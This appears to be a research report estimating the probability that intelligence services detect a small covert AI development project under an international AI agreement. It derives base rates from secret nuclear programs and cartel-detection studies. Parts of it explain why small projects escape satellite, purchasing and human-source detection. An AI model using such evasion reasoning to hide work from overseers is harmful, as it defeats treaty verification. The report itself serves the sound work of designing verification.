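# Estimating the chance that intelligence services detect a small, secret AI project

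## What is being estimated, and what counts as detection

Several proposed international agreements would limit or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. A government that signs one would rely partly on intelligence services to learn whether the other parties, or people on their territory, are continuing in secret. The quantity being estimated is the probability that those services find a covert project, meaning an AI effort whose existence or purpose its organisers hide from outside governments. The hard case is a low-infrastructure project, which needs only modest computing hardware and a small staff. Nobody has a record of how often services find such projects, so any estimate has to rely on related cases and stated assumptions.

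Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: stopping the misuse of chips under inspection, steering newly made chips into inspected sites, and finding chips hidden from inspectors. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of hardware needed for a violation falls, because inspectors must first discover that the chips exist. If they cannot, the agreement covers only the hardware that members chose to declare.

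The chance of detecting a secret AI project affects what a government can sensibly agree to. If such a project had a 90% chance of being exposed before it made much progress, fear of exposure would do much to keep members from breaking the agreement. At 10%, the agreement would depend on something else, such as control of the chip supply, and its members should probably not expect it to hold for long.

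The largest training runs are fairly easy to detect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, put the largest AI data center it had observed in May 2026 at about 760,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI work. The record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that outsiders can work out a site's power capacity from satellite pictures, because the chips give off so much heat that they need huge chillers and cooling towers. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, using satellite images, permits and other public material. Companies had announced many of those sites themselves, so the figure is better evidence of how visible large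 sites are than of how well anyone would detect a site that someone was trying to hide.

### Why a dangerous project might be small

The worry about small projects rests on the possibility that a future algorithm will need far less computing than today's. *Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) makes the boldest version of this case, under the old phrase "brain in a box in a basement". The human cortex appears to run much the same learning algorithm throughout, and its design has to fit in a rather small genome. Byrnes concludes that a compact and very powerful learning algorithm exists, though nobody has yet worked out what it is. In his view, large language models lack this algorithm and make up for it with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. He expects that they will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially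 every domain, but that a different kind of AI will.

If Byrnes is right about that, the amount of computing language models need is a poor guide to what their successor will need. He guesses, from his views on what computations the brain performs, that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks, and he thinks governments would find it all but impossible to track purchases on that scale. He expects that getting from the new approach's first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. Once the method became known, he thinks tens of thousands of actors could use it.

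The main doubt is about the order of events. A critic who replied at length under *Foom & Doom 1* expects the first versions of any new approach to be inefficient, so they would first be useful only on very large clusters. The critic therefore expects someone to automate big parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. As evidence, the critic cites chess and Go, where programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill.

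Evidence from language models partly supports the doubt. MIT FutureTech, a research group, tested algorithmic innovations from the past decade and found that most of them saved little compute at any training scale, less than tenfold combined. Most of the decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that, according to industry practitioners, many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. However, it also cites a count in which about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Modest hardware has evidently been enough to come up with many good ideas, even if not to show that they work at scale.

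Byrnes replies, in a note added in July 2026, that any long series of gradual improvements comes from language models' particular reliance on data and computing, which brain-like AI would not share. This probably can't be settled until someone builds such a system. But the doubt is more about who would build it first than about whether a small group could build it at all. A team that started after others had published or leaked the method would not have to pay for the inefficient early versions, and an agreement meant to last for decades has to account for such latecomers.

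The worry can also arise without a new paradigm. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China inspect each other's AI chips. The deal is meant to be "trustless", meaning that each side should gain from it even while expecting the other to cheat as hard as it can. That looks workable while dangerous training needs giant data centers (the project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips). But chips and algorithms improve every year. Once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, Alexander writes, "trustless deals become impossible", because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

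It is unclear how soon that might happen. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) collects three estimates under which the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that pace, it would fall about a thousandfold, or ten halvings, in five to seven years. This extrapolation is shaky because if most past gains depended on scale, as MIT FutureTech found, a small cluster would not get their full benefit.

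### How services learn of a project

Intelligence services have five main channels for detecting a secret AI project. Human sources are people with inside knowledge, such as whistleblowers, employees who talk carelessly, and recruited agents. Intercepted communications are calls, messages and network traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests collecting these from AI developers, data centers and chip producers. Imagery means satellite and aerial pictures, including infrared ones. Purchasing and financial records can reveal chip rentals, unusual hiring, or orders for the many specialised parts a data center needs besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that suppliers' documents can reveal such orders. Open sources are public material such as research papers, news reports and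 social media posts.

As a project shrinks, some of these channels weaken sooner than others, and satellite imagery is among the first. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities nobody is trying to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and are much less detectable below that. One draft treaty, however, would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. Even for large sites, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats imagery as one method among several. Scher observes that chips and data centers are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. He concludes that such work looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programs.

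Detection through human sources depends more on a project's headcount than on its hardware, so these sources are relatively more important for finding a small project. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that running a data center takes cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as AI researchers, and that even a carefully compartmentalised state project would probably involve many people, any of whom might talk. They also expect whistleblowers, since states would sign such a treaty only when concern about AI was widespread. A team of thirty has fewer potential whistleblowers than a team of three thousand, and its members may know and trust one another, but any of them could still have second thoughts or confide in family or former colleagues. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, argues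 more generally in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that human intelligence will keep its value as AI changes the rest of espionage.

### Searching for an unknown project and watching a known suspect

Scher separates intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets from the search for targets that no one has yet identified. Both tasks use the same five channels. With a known suspect, such as an AI company that has had to stop its frontier research, a service can choose whose messages to intercept, approach particular employees and compare this year's purchases with last year's. In a general search, the service must first decide where to look.

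A false alarm is an innocent activity that a service flags as a covert project, and the number of false alarms depends heavily on how many sites the service tests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100-equivalents draw. If an analyst's test wrongly flagged one innocent site in a hundred, which would be very good, testing 20,000 sites would produce about 200 false alarms. The analyst would then have to pick out the one real project from among them, if the test flagged it at all. On a watch list of ten suspects, the same test would most likely produce no false alarms, and a positive result would deserve serious follow-up.

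Epoch AI's work is a peacetime example. Its *Methodology* describes starting with company announcements, news outlets, other databases and social media posts, then analyzing satellite pictures and permits in detail. The detailed analysis usually starts from a lead. Nobody announces a covert project, so the same analysts would have to find their lead some other way.

A service can also look for a project's people instead of its buildings. Scher thinks the skills needed for frontier AI are rare enough that the researchers who matter plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands. That is a lot of people to watch closely, but it gives a general search a starting point. This approach will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, since Scher considers them much harder to detect than human researchers, especially models small enough to run on consumer hardware.

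A success rate observed among known suspects will nearly always be too high for projects that nobody suspects, so it cannot simply be applied to them.

### Four levels of detection

Saying that a service "knew about" a secret project can mean quite different things. The weakest sense is suspicion, which is a reason to look further. Gaps in the accounts of chip sales can raise suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that, of roughly 20.2 million AI chips in the world, between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Some of these could be in hidden clusters, but the gap doesn't implicate anyone in particular.

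Identification of purpose is the step at which a service concludes what an activity is for. The evidence is often insufficient for this. A utility's records can show a steady load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospital campuses can produce similar records. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that techniques for sensing underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other buried structures.

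Locating a project means knowing where its people and machines are. Analysts may learn this before they learn the project's purpose, as when they spot an odd building but cannot tell what goes on inside, or afterward, as when an informant describes the project but doesn't know the address. Sales records also tend to leave the location unknown, because they can identify the company that owns a batch of chips without showing which building houses them.

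The most demanding level is proof good enough to act on. The evidence must persuade people outside the service, such as allied governments, an international inspectorate or a judge. Scher discusses international search warrants that might need approval from a judge the host country had agreed to. The precedents suggest that governments are slow to act. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever made such a demand. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow a discovery, and a service might well learn of a project years before its government acted.

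Here, detection means that an outside intelligence service has concluded, from specific evidence, that a particular covert project exists. The service must have identified the project's purpose, but it need not know the project's location or have evidence that would satisfy a tribunal. A general belief that a rival must be cheating does not count, even if it is correct.

How detection is defined affects every count based on it. An analyst who dates detection from the first suspicion will find that services are quick and successful, but will also have to accept many false alarms. An analyst who waits for proof may look at the same cases and find the services slow.

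### Ever found, found in time, found per year

Even once detection is defined, an estimate needs a time frame. If the question is whether a service will ever find the project, a defector's account twenty years later counts as detection. This is the natural question for historians, and it gives the highest estimates.

A treaty's members care about timely detection, which means detecting a project early enough to act before it reaches its goal. A government also needs time to check the report, consult its allies and decide on a response. If a project needs three years and a response takes six months, detection after two and a half years is too late. Byrnes's figures leave little time for detection and response, because he puts the dangerous stretch of the work at two years at most, and possibly a single training run.

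The third way of asking is for the chance per year. The detection rate, written λ (the Greek letter lambda), is the chance per unit of time that a service finds a project that has stayed hidden until then. Analysts find it convenient because it lets them compare projects that lasted for different lengths of time, and because the probability of detection by any given deadline follows from it:

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

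Here P is the probability that a service has found the project by time t, and exp is the exponential function. The formula comes from dividing the project's life into many short intervals. The chance of detection in each interval is λ times its length, and the chance of staying hidden is one minus that. The chance of staying hidden throughout is the product of these probabilities, which approaches exp(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of detection is therefore 1 − exp(−λt).

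At a rate of 0.1 a year, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, λt over three years is 0.3, exp(−0.3) is about 0.74, and P is about 26%. Adding 10% for each year would give 30%, which is too high because a project found in the first year cannot be found again in the second. If a government needed six months to respond, t would fall to two and a half years and the chance of timely detection to 22%.

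An analyst can also use the formula to calculate a yearly rate from the historical record. If services found a share P of some group of projects within t years, the rate is λ = −ln(1 − P)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula assumes that the detection rate stays constant over a project's life, but a burst of hiring or a large purchase may raise it for a while. It also assumes that all the projects in a group are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of them face a rate of 0.2 a year and the other half are practically invisible. The average rate is still 0.1, but the share found is 23% after three years, where the formula gives 26%, and 43% after ten years, where it gives 63%. The error is tolerable over a few years but serious over decades, so the formula's implication that a service eventually finds every project that runs long enough should not be taken literally.

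### Base rates and the example project

To estimate λ, forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases they consider comparable. Byrnes uses this method when he considers the objection that someone would already have found a much better kind of AI if one existed. He concedes that the base rate is low, since technologies with great profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier. He then lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, and argues that the human brain is specific evidence strong enough to outweigh the general pattern.

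The choice of reference class often decides the result, and reasonable people choose differently. The obvious class, past secret AI projects, has no usable cases. Scher suggests that the methods for finding such projects might resemble those once used against secret programs to build weapons of mass destruction, which makes those programs the natural source for a starting figure. They generally involved more people and much heavier equipment than a small AI project would, so the starting figure needs adjusting, and each adjustment adds uncertainty.

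This report bases its adjustments on one example project, which has 30 staff, hardware equivalent to 500 H100s, and a plan to reach its goal in three years. That is 90 person-years of work, three times the top of Byrnes's range, on about fifty times the hardware he expects researchers to use, so the example leaves plenty of room for him to have underestimated what such a project needs. Its hardware is still only about 1/1,500 of that in the largest data center Epoch AI had observed as of May 2026. Detection is timely if it leaves a government enough time to respond before the end of the third year.

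## Calculating a base rate from secret weapons programs

To calculate a detection rate from past secret programs, an analyst needs to know when each program began and when a foreign intelligence service found it. The rate is the number of discoveries divided by the total number of years the programs stayed hidden. Historians dispute many of the real dates, so the first example uses invented ones.

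### The method on invented figures

Suppose historians know of 15 secret programs. Foreign services found 12 of them, and the hidden periods of those 12 add up to 60 years. The other three ran for a combined 20 years and ended undetected. That makes 12 discoveries in 80 program-years, a rate of 12/80 = 0.15 a year. For a project that runs for three years, λt is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, and the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−0.45), or about 36%.

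The three programs that escaped are censored cases, meaning that they ended, or were last observed, before anyone detected them. We know only the minimum time they would have stayed hidden, so their years count toward the total but they add no detections. Dropping them would leave only programs that were caught and give a rate of 12/60 = 0.20 a year, or a 45% chance of detection over three years.

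Dividing discoveries by hidden years follows from assuming a constant discovery rate, λ. A program that a service found after t years contributes a factor of λ exp(−λt), the chance of staying hidden for t years multiplied by the rate of discovery at that moment. A program that ended after t years without being found contributes only exp(−λt). With d discoveries and a total of T hidden years across all programs, the product of these factors is λᵈ exp(−λT). The observed history is most likely when this product is largest, which happens at λ = d/T.

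Luck could easily have made the number of discoveries eight or sixteen instead of twelve. The lower limit of the usual 95% interval is the rate at which 12 or more discoveries would have had a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer would have had that chance. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, those limits are 6.2 and 21.0 expected discoveries. Dividing by 80 years gives 0.08 to 0.26 discoveries a year, or a 21% to 54% chance of discovery over three years. This interval accounts only for luck and assumes that the dates are right and that the 15 programs are a fair sample.

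### The record of real programs

The most favourable reading of the historical record comes from a 2005 National Academies report, *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed ten countries, from the Soviet Union to Libya, and concluded that in every known case US intelligence had learned of the effort relatively early and well before the country had a nuclear device. They also reported early indications in six other countries that gave up their programs, including Sweden and Taiwan.

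"Relatively early" is hard to turn into a rate because the National Academies measured backward from the first bomb, not forward from the start of the program. They report that Pakistan's effort was apparent by the mid-1970s. For South Africa, the key date is 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that a Soviet satellite had found an apparent nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Neither account gives a clear date for the start of the program.

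The start and discovery of Israel's reactor project at Dimona can both be dated, and the dates make the discovery look much less prompt. The National Academies count Dimona among the successes, partly because the United States photographed the site in the late 1950s. Cohen and Burr (2015), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the case, call it an intelligence failure. Israel committed itself to a nuclear program in 1955 and signed a secret agreement with France on 3 October 1957. American diplomats in Tel Aviv heard of the project from an official of an American company in the summer of 1960, when construction had been under way for two years or more.

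The US government already had several clues by then. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission had mentioned an "experimental reactor" to an American diplomat, but US intelligence assumed he meant a small research reactor at another site. The embassy's report went into a research and development file, where anyone tracing Israel's nuclear work would have had trouble finding it. Cohen and Burr think that discovering the project a year or two sooner might have ended it, since the United States could have pressed France and Norway to stop supplying it.

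Whether a program counts as detected also depends on who was looking. Soviet intelligence had excellent access to the Manhattan Project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the physicists Klaus Fuchs, who began spying in Britain and continued after he joined the project, and Ted Hall, who volunteered to spy in 1944 at the age of 19. Spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. But Germany is generally thought to have missed the project. A base rate that counts a program as detected if any service found it will be too high for a government that has to rely on its own service.

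India's 1974 explosion is a true censored case. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments, dates India's formal return to work on nuclear devices to 1972. In 1969, British intelligence had promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, but conceded that India could prepare a mere demonstration quickly and in secret. It gave no warning before India exploded a device in May 1974. According to the National Academies, US intelligence knew that India could test at any time but did not detect the preparations.

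Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a worse failure to detect a program in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb while international inspectors were visiting the country. Iraq did some of the secret work in buildings next to the sites they inspected. In Baker's account, outsiders discovered the program only because a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. The National Academies judge the failure less harshly, citing considerable evidence of a buildup during the 1980s, but they agree that the program was larger than anyone had believed.

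For years, experts doubted the discovery of North Korea's uranium enrichment. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Pakistan appeared to have passed centrifuge technology to North Korea in the late 1990s and that a US official accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program in 2002. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials went through the evidence year by year for Al Kibar, a reactor that Syria built in its eastern desert with North Korean help.

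The table lists these cases with several others. A blank cell means that the date or number is unknown.

| Program | Start | First solid outside evidence | Staff | What gave it away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | | 1944 or earlier | Tens of thousands | Soviet spies among its scientists | *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* |
| First Soviet bomb | | Soon after the Second World War | | Many sources combined, including published literature | National Academies |
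| Dimona, Israel | 1957 | 1960 | | An American company official | Cohen and Burr |
| China's first bomb | | Two years before the first test | | Satellite and aerial photographs | National Academies |
| India's 1974 device | 1972 | None before the test | | The test itself | *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* |
| Pakistan's bomb | | Mid-1970s | | | National Academies |
| South Africa's bomb | | 1977 | 1,000 in all, at most 300 at once | Test site found by a Soviet satellite | National Academies |
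| Iraq before 1991 | | 1991 | | Defeat in the Gulf War | Baker |
| North Korean enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002 | | Signs of centrifuge technology from Pakistan | Koch |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | | 2002 | | An Iranian opposition group, though US intelligence may have known first | National Academies; Baker |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | | | | Western intelligence | Baker |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | | Photographs taken inside the building | *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* |
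| Libya's program | | | | Long suspected; Libya disclosed the details in 2004 under pressure | National Academies |
| Russian missile banned by treaty | About five years before the US accusation | No later than the accusation | | Probably flight tests | Baker |

### Al Kibar at each level of detection

US intelligence reached the four levels of detection at Al Kibar years apart. In 2001, the year construction probably began, it learned of cooperation between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. Analysts then reviewed older material and estimated that the cooperation had started as early as 1997. If suspicion counts as detection, the reactor was hidden for almost no time.

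By 2003 analysts judged from the people involved that the contacts were probably nuclear-related, but they had no details of the work or its location. Generously, this could be counted as identifying the project's purpose after two years. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in one region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite pictures and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates, so locating the site took four or five years. They could not tell from the pictures what the building was for, because Syria had disguised its shape with thin outer walls and a false roof, and none of the cooling or electrical equipment they would expect at a reactor was visible.

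In the spring of 2007, US intelligence obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite pictures and concluded that the building was a reactor. That conclusion counts as detection in the sense used here, and it came about six years after construction began.

How long it took to prove that Al Kibar was a reactor depends on who had to be convinced. Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007. The US government gave the public its account only in April 2008, in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008). Even then, Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) relayed a press report that US intelligence had formally declared only "low confidence" that the site played a role in a Syrian nuclear program. The International Atomic Energy Agency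 (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, took several years after the bombing to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor. If a treaty had required its members to wait for the IAEA's finding, Al Kibar would be a censored case, because the reactor was destroyed before the agency reached one.

The discovery came after six years of construction and left governments only a few months to decide what to do. Officials judged that the reactor could have started up at any point from early August 2007, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

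### The rate from the real cases

Six of the fourteen programs have either usable start and end dates or a usable length. Intelligence services found four of them, after a total of about 18 hidden years: Dimona after about 3 years (from the French agreement to late 1960), North Korean enrichment after about 4 (taking "late 1990s" as 1998), the Russian missile after about 5 and Al Kibar after about 6. India's device adds 2 censored years. Iraq adds 10 more if the count runs from 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor, to the 1991 war, though the 1981 start is an assumption. This count follows Baker in treating Iraq as censored because military defeat exposed the program.

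The total is 4 discoveries in 30 program-years, so the detection rate λ is 4/30, or about 0.13 a year. Over three years the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. If a government needs six months to respond, the chance of detecting the project in time is 28%.

With a count of only four, the 95% interval is very wide. It runs from 1.1 to 10.2 expected discoveries, or 0.04 to 0.34 a year. The chance of discovery within three years could be anywhere from 10% to 64%.

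An analyst could reasonably have made several of the choices differently:

| Choice | Discoveries | Hidden years | Rate per year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 4 | 30 | 0.13 | 33% |
| Score Al Kibar at first suspicion | 4 | 24 | 0.17 | 39% |
| Score Al Kibar at the inspectors' finding | 3 | 30 | 0.10 | 26% |
| Start Dimona in 1955 and Al Kibar in 1997 | 4 | 36 | 0.11 | 28% |
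| Count Iraq as a discovery in 1991 | 5 | 30 | 0.17 | 39% |
| Add five undated discoveries at 2 years each | 9 | 40 | 0.23 | 49% |

Changing the definition of detection for one reactor, Al Kibar, moves the estimate from 26% to 39%. That is a large change for a single case, but much smaller than the width of the statistical interval. Adding more cases with good dates would therefore improve the estimate more than further argument over Al Kibar.

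The last row is meant to correct a bias in the sample. Slow or embarrassing discoveries tend to be well documented, because governments and historians investigate what went wrong. Dimona, for example, has a documented start partly because officials held a post-mortem. The Manhattan Project, the first Soviet bomb, China, Pakistan and South Africa have no starting date in the table, but outsiders apparently learned of all of them fairly early. The 2 years assigned to each is a guess, and at 4 years each the result would be 42%. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it cannot include programs that nobody ever found.

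### What inspectors missed and analysts exaggerated

Most discoveries of undeclared nuclear facilities have come from intelligence services rather than international inspectors. Baker identifies four countries in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence services. In Iraq, the UN Security Council had given inspectors unusual powers after the country's defeat.

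Ordinary inspections focused on the facilities that governments had declared, and they missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Experts cited by Baker say the negotiators who designed those inspections had assumed that national intelligence services would detect and report any secret facilities. Iraq proved them wrong, and governments responded with a stronger system, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit undeclared places. Baker finds no major failure under this system but considers it nearly untested, because almost no country is known to have pursued a weapon while subject to it.

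Baker is fairly positive about nuclear verification overall. Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons after promising not to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none acquired them while still a member. This record is less reassuring about the detection rate, λ, because the treaty can succeed without anyone discovering the program. If a government abandons a program after ten undiscovered years, the estimate of λ still has to include those ten years without a discovery.

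Intelligence services have also overestimated weapons programs. "Misestimation" (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, catalogues American overestimates and underestimates. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined 16 of the 25 countries thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy reasons. Koch, reporting on Montgomery's research in 2010, puts the overestimates at nine out of 16.

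This is compatible with the National Academies' favourable assessment of early warning, because a service can correctly detect a program but misjudge its progress. For example, the National Academies credit US intelligence with understanding the purpose of the Soviet bomb program well before its first test in August 1949, but note that the test came sooner than most analysts had expected. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton's book treats the same case as a failure to produce valuable intelligence.

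Early suspicion is weaker evidence of skill if a service habitually overestimates, because a service that suspects too many countries will be early on the real programs partly by chance. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* argues that this habit was not general. In the Indian and Argentine cases, the three countries' agencies did not routinely inflate the danger unless they expected an arms race. More information about a government's intentions did not by itself make their judgments more accurate.

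Cases can be difficult to score even in hindsight. In 2010 Montgomery considered the American finding on North Korean enrichment dubious, because imported centrifuges did not prove that a developed program existed. That November, North Korea showed visiting Americans a centrifuge plant. An analyst compiling the table a few months earlier might well have scored the case as a false alarm and counted only three discoveries.

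### From reactors and enrichment plants to AI

The National Academies judged that a secret nuclear weapons program "very likely would not escape early detection" because of the facilities it needs. A reactor able to make enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year produces roughly 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. Plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel release krypton-85, a radioactive gas. An IAEA study estimated that instruments could detect this gas more than 100 kilometres downwind. An AI project also produces heat, but it does not release radioactive gas.

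They were much less confident about small centrifuge plants. A plant that enriches enough uranium for about ten bombs a year needs roughly 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, comparable to many large commercial buildings. The example AI project, with its 500 H100-equivalents, would draw about 500 kilowatts and need far less space. It is physically more like a centrifuge plant than a reactor, so discoveries that depended on large structures are poor evidence of how likely it is to be detected.

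Staff numbers are another reason to doubt that the base rate from weapons programs applies to a small AI project. The National Academies thought that even an experienced country would need at least several hundred people for a completely secret weapons program, and that a leak from any one of them could expose it. The example project has 30 people. Nuclear programs also needed foreign help more often than an AI project might. French and Norwegian suppliers knew about Dimona, and North Korean specialists travelled to Syria, where US intelligence noticed them. A project that uses chips already in the country and hires locally would give outsiders fewer chances to learn about it.

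On the other hand, satellite pictures did not expose most of these programs. Spies revealed the Manhattan Project, a talkative businessman revealed Dimona, and an opposition group revealed Natanz. Analysts had a satellite picture of the building at Al Kibar for a year or more, but didn't know what it was until they obtained photographs from inside. Intelligence services could still use human sources to detect an AI project.

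A rough stress test is to suppose that services had missed the two programs whose identification depended most on large physical objects, Al Kibar and the Russian missile. Both would become censored cases, leaving 2 discoveries in 30 years. The rate would fall to 0.07 a year and the three-year chance to 18%, with an interval from 2% to 51%. The true figure would be a little lower, because the 30 years don't include the extra time the two programs would have stayed hidden.

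All fourteen cases concern nuclear weapons or missiles. Biological programs, including the large Soviet one, needed neither reactors nor enrichment plants, so in that respect they might be a closer match to a small AI project. Adding them would probably lower the base rate. Baker's lessons for AI don't cover small projects either, because they concern development that uses thousands of specialised chips.

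Most of the countries in the table were also under suspicion, or at least regular observation, before anyone found their programs. In March 1958 the State Department called its need for information on Israel's atomic work "urgent", but it didn't learn of Dimona for more than two years. The rate of 0.13 a year is therefore closer to the detection rate for suspects already being watched than to the rate for a group that nobody has thought to watch.

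An AI agreement could improve on these conditions. The National Academies expected much better results where governments had to declare their facilities, inspectors could visit suspicious sites and the law protected people who reported violations. Few of the programs in the table faced all three measures. They would help most against a project whose staff knew their work was illegal and had someone safe to tell, and less against a small team of committed people.

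## Correcting for secret activities that were never found

A list of known secret programs leaves out any program that stayed secret. The list can include every program that intelligence services detected, but only some of those they missed. This selection bias makes the services look better at detection than they are.

Accounting for programs that were never found can greatly lower the estimated detection rate. On a generous reading of the weapons table, outsiders found 12 of the 14 programs (86%) while they were active, all except India's and Iraq's. Suppose there were another ten programs that outsiders never learned of. Outsiders would then have found only 12 of 24 (50%) while they were active. The undetected share, meaning the fraction of all covert efforts of a given kind that are never found, would be 10 of 24 (42%).

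The list overstates the success rate more when fewer of the missed programs come to light later, through a weapons test, a lost war, an opened archive or a confession. If services find a share p of all programs while they are active, and a share r of the rest surface afterward, the success rate on the list will be p / (p + r(1 − p)). In the example, p is one half and r is one sixth (2 of the 12 missed programs), which gives 86%. The rate on the list equals the true rate only if r is 1. For nuclear programs r is probably high, since a bomb test is hard to hide and historians have had decades to look. For a thirty-person AI project that shut down quietly, r could be close to zero.

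Economists who study price fixing and corporate fraud have the same problem with undetected cases and have tried several ways to correct for it. Their cases resemble a small AI project more than a secret nuclear reactor does, because they involve a few people in ordinary offices who have strong reasons to keep quiet.

### How long exposed cartels lasted

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or share out a market. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated the chance of catching a cartel from the lengths of conspiracies that the US Justice Department had exposed. The younger the exposed cartels are, the more quickly cartels must usually end.

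Their model assumes that new cartels form at a steady rate and that each existing cartel has a constant chance of ending. Under those assumptions, λ is one divided by the average length. As with the weapons programs, this is the number of discoveries divided by the total hidden years, but this sample has no censored cases. The average was 5.2 to 7.3 years, depending on how they dated uncertain starts, so λ was 0.14 to 0.19. The chance of being caught in a given year was therefore at most 13% to 17%.

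Other papers have repeated this estimate elsewhere. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) got almost the same answer for the European Union. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) got a lower one, because the Spanish cartels lasted 9.4 years on average and one lasted 34. The newest estimate, for Peru, in *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026), is higher, with a midpoint of 25%. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration ...* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) reanalyzed the American data with a more careful model.

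| Study | Exposed cartels | Yearly estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | 184 US convictions, 1961–88 | 13–17% |
| Combe and colleagues | 86 EU convictions, 1969–2007 | 13% |
| Harrington and Wei | 224 US cartels formed in 1960–85 | 17% |
| García-Verdugo and colleagues | 70 Spanish cases decided in 2011–18 | 11% |
| Galano and García Oré | Peruvian cases since 1992 | 18–31% |

These figures are upper bounds on the chance of getting caught, though people often quote them as the chance itself. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because its members fall out, and we can't tell from the lengths of exposed cartels how often each happens. For example, cartels might last six years on average in two countries, but in one the authorities break up every cartel, while in the other nine out of ten collapse in quarrels and are never discovered. If every cartel within a country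 faces the same risks, the exposed cartels will have the same average length in both countries.

In Harrington and Wei's formula, a cartel survives the year with probability (1 − c)(1 − q), where c is the yearly chance of collapse and q the yearly chance of discovery. The durations are enough to estimate that product, but not c and q separately. If cartels have a 17% chance of ending each year, the share that authorities never find is 1 − q/0.17 (assuming that a cartel that has just collapsed is as easy to discover as an active one). That share is 12% if q is 15% and 88% if q is 2%, and both values of q fit the data equally well.

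Even specialists often make this mistake. A brief by economists and professors to a US appeals court cited the duration studies to support the claim that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington and Wei reply that the studies provide no basis for any such figure, and admit that one of them had earlier misread the 15% as others had.

An independent estimate of the collapse rate would help. Harrington and Wei mention one from Finland, where cartels were legal for decades and only about 4% ended each year. If illegal American cartels had collapsed at that rate, q would have been about 13.5% and authorities would have missed only a fifth of them. But illegal cartels probably collapse more often, since their members can't meet openly or enforce a written contract, so authorities probably missed more than a fifth.

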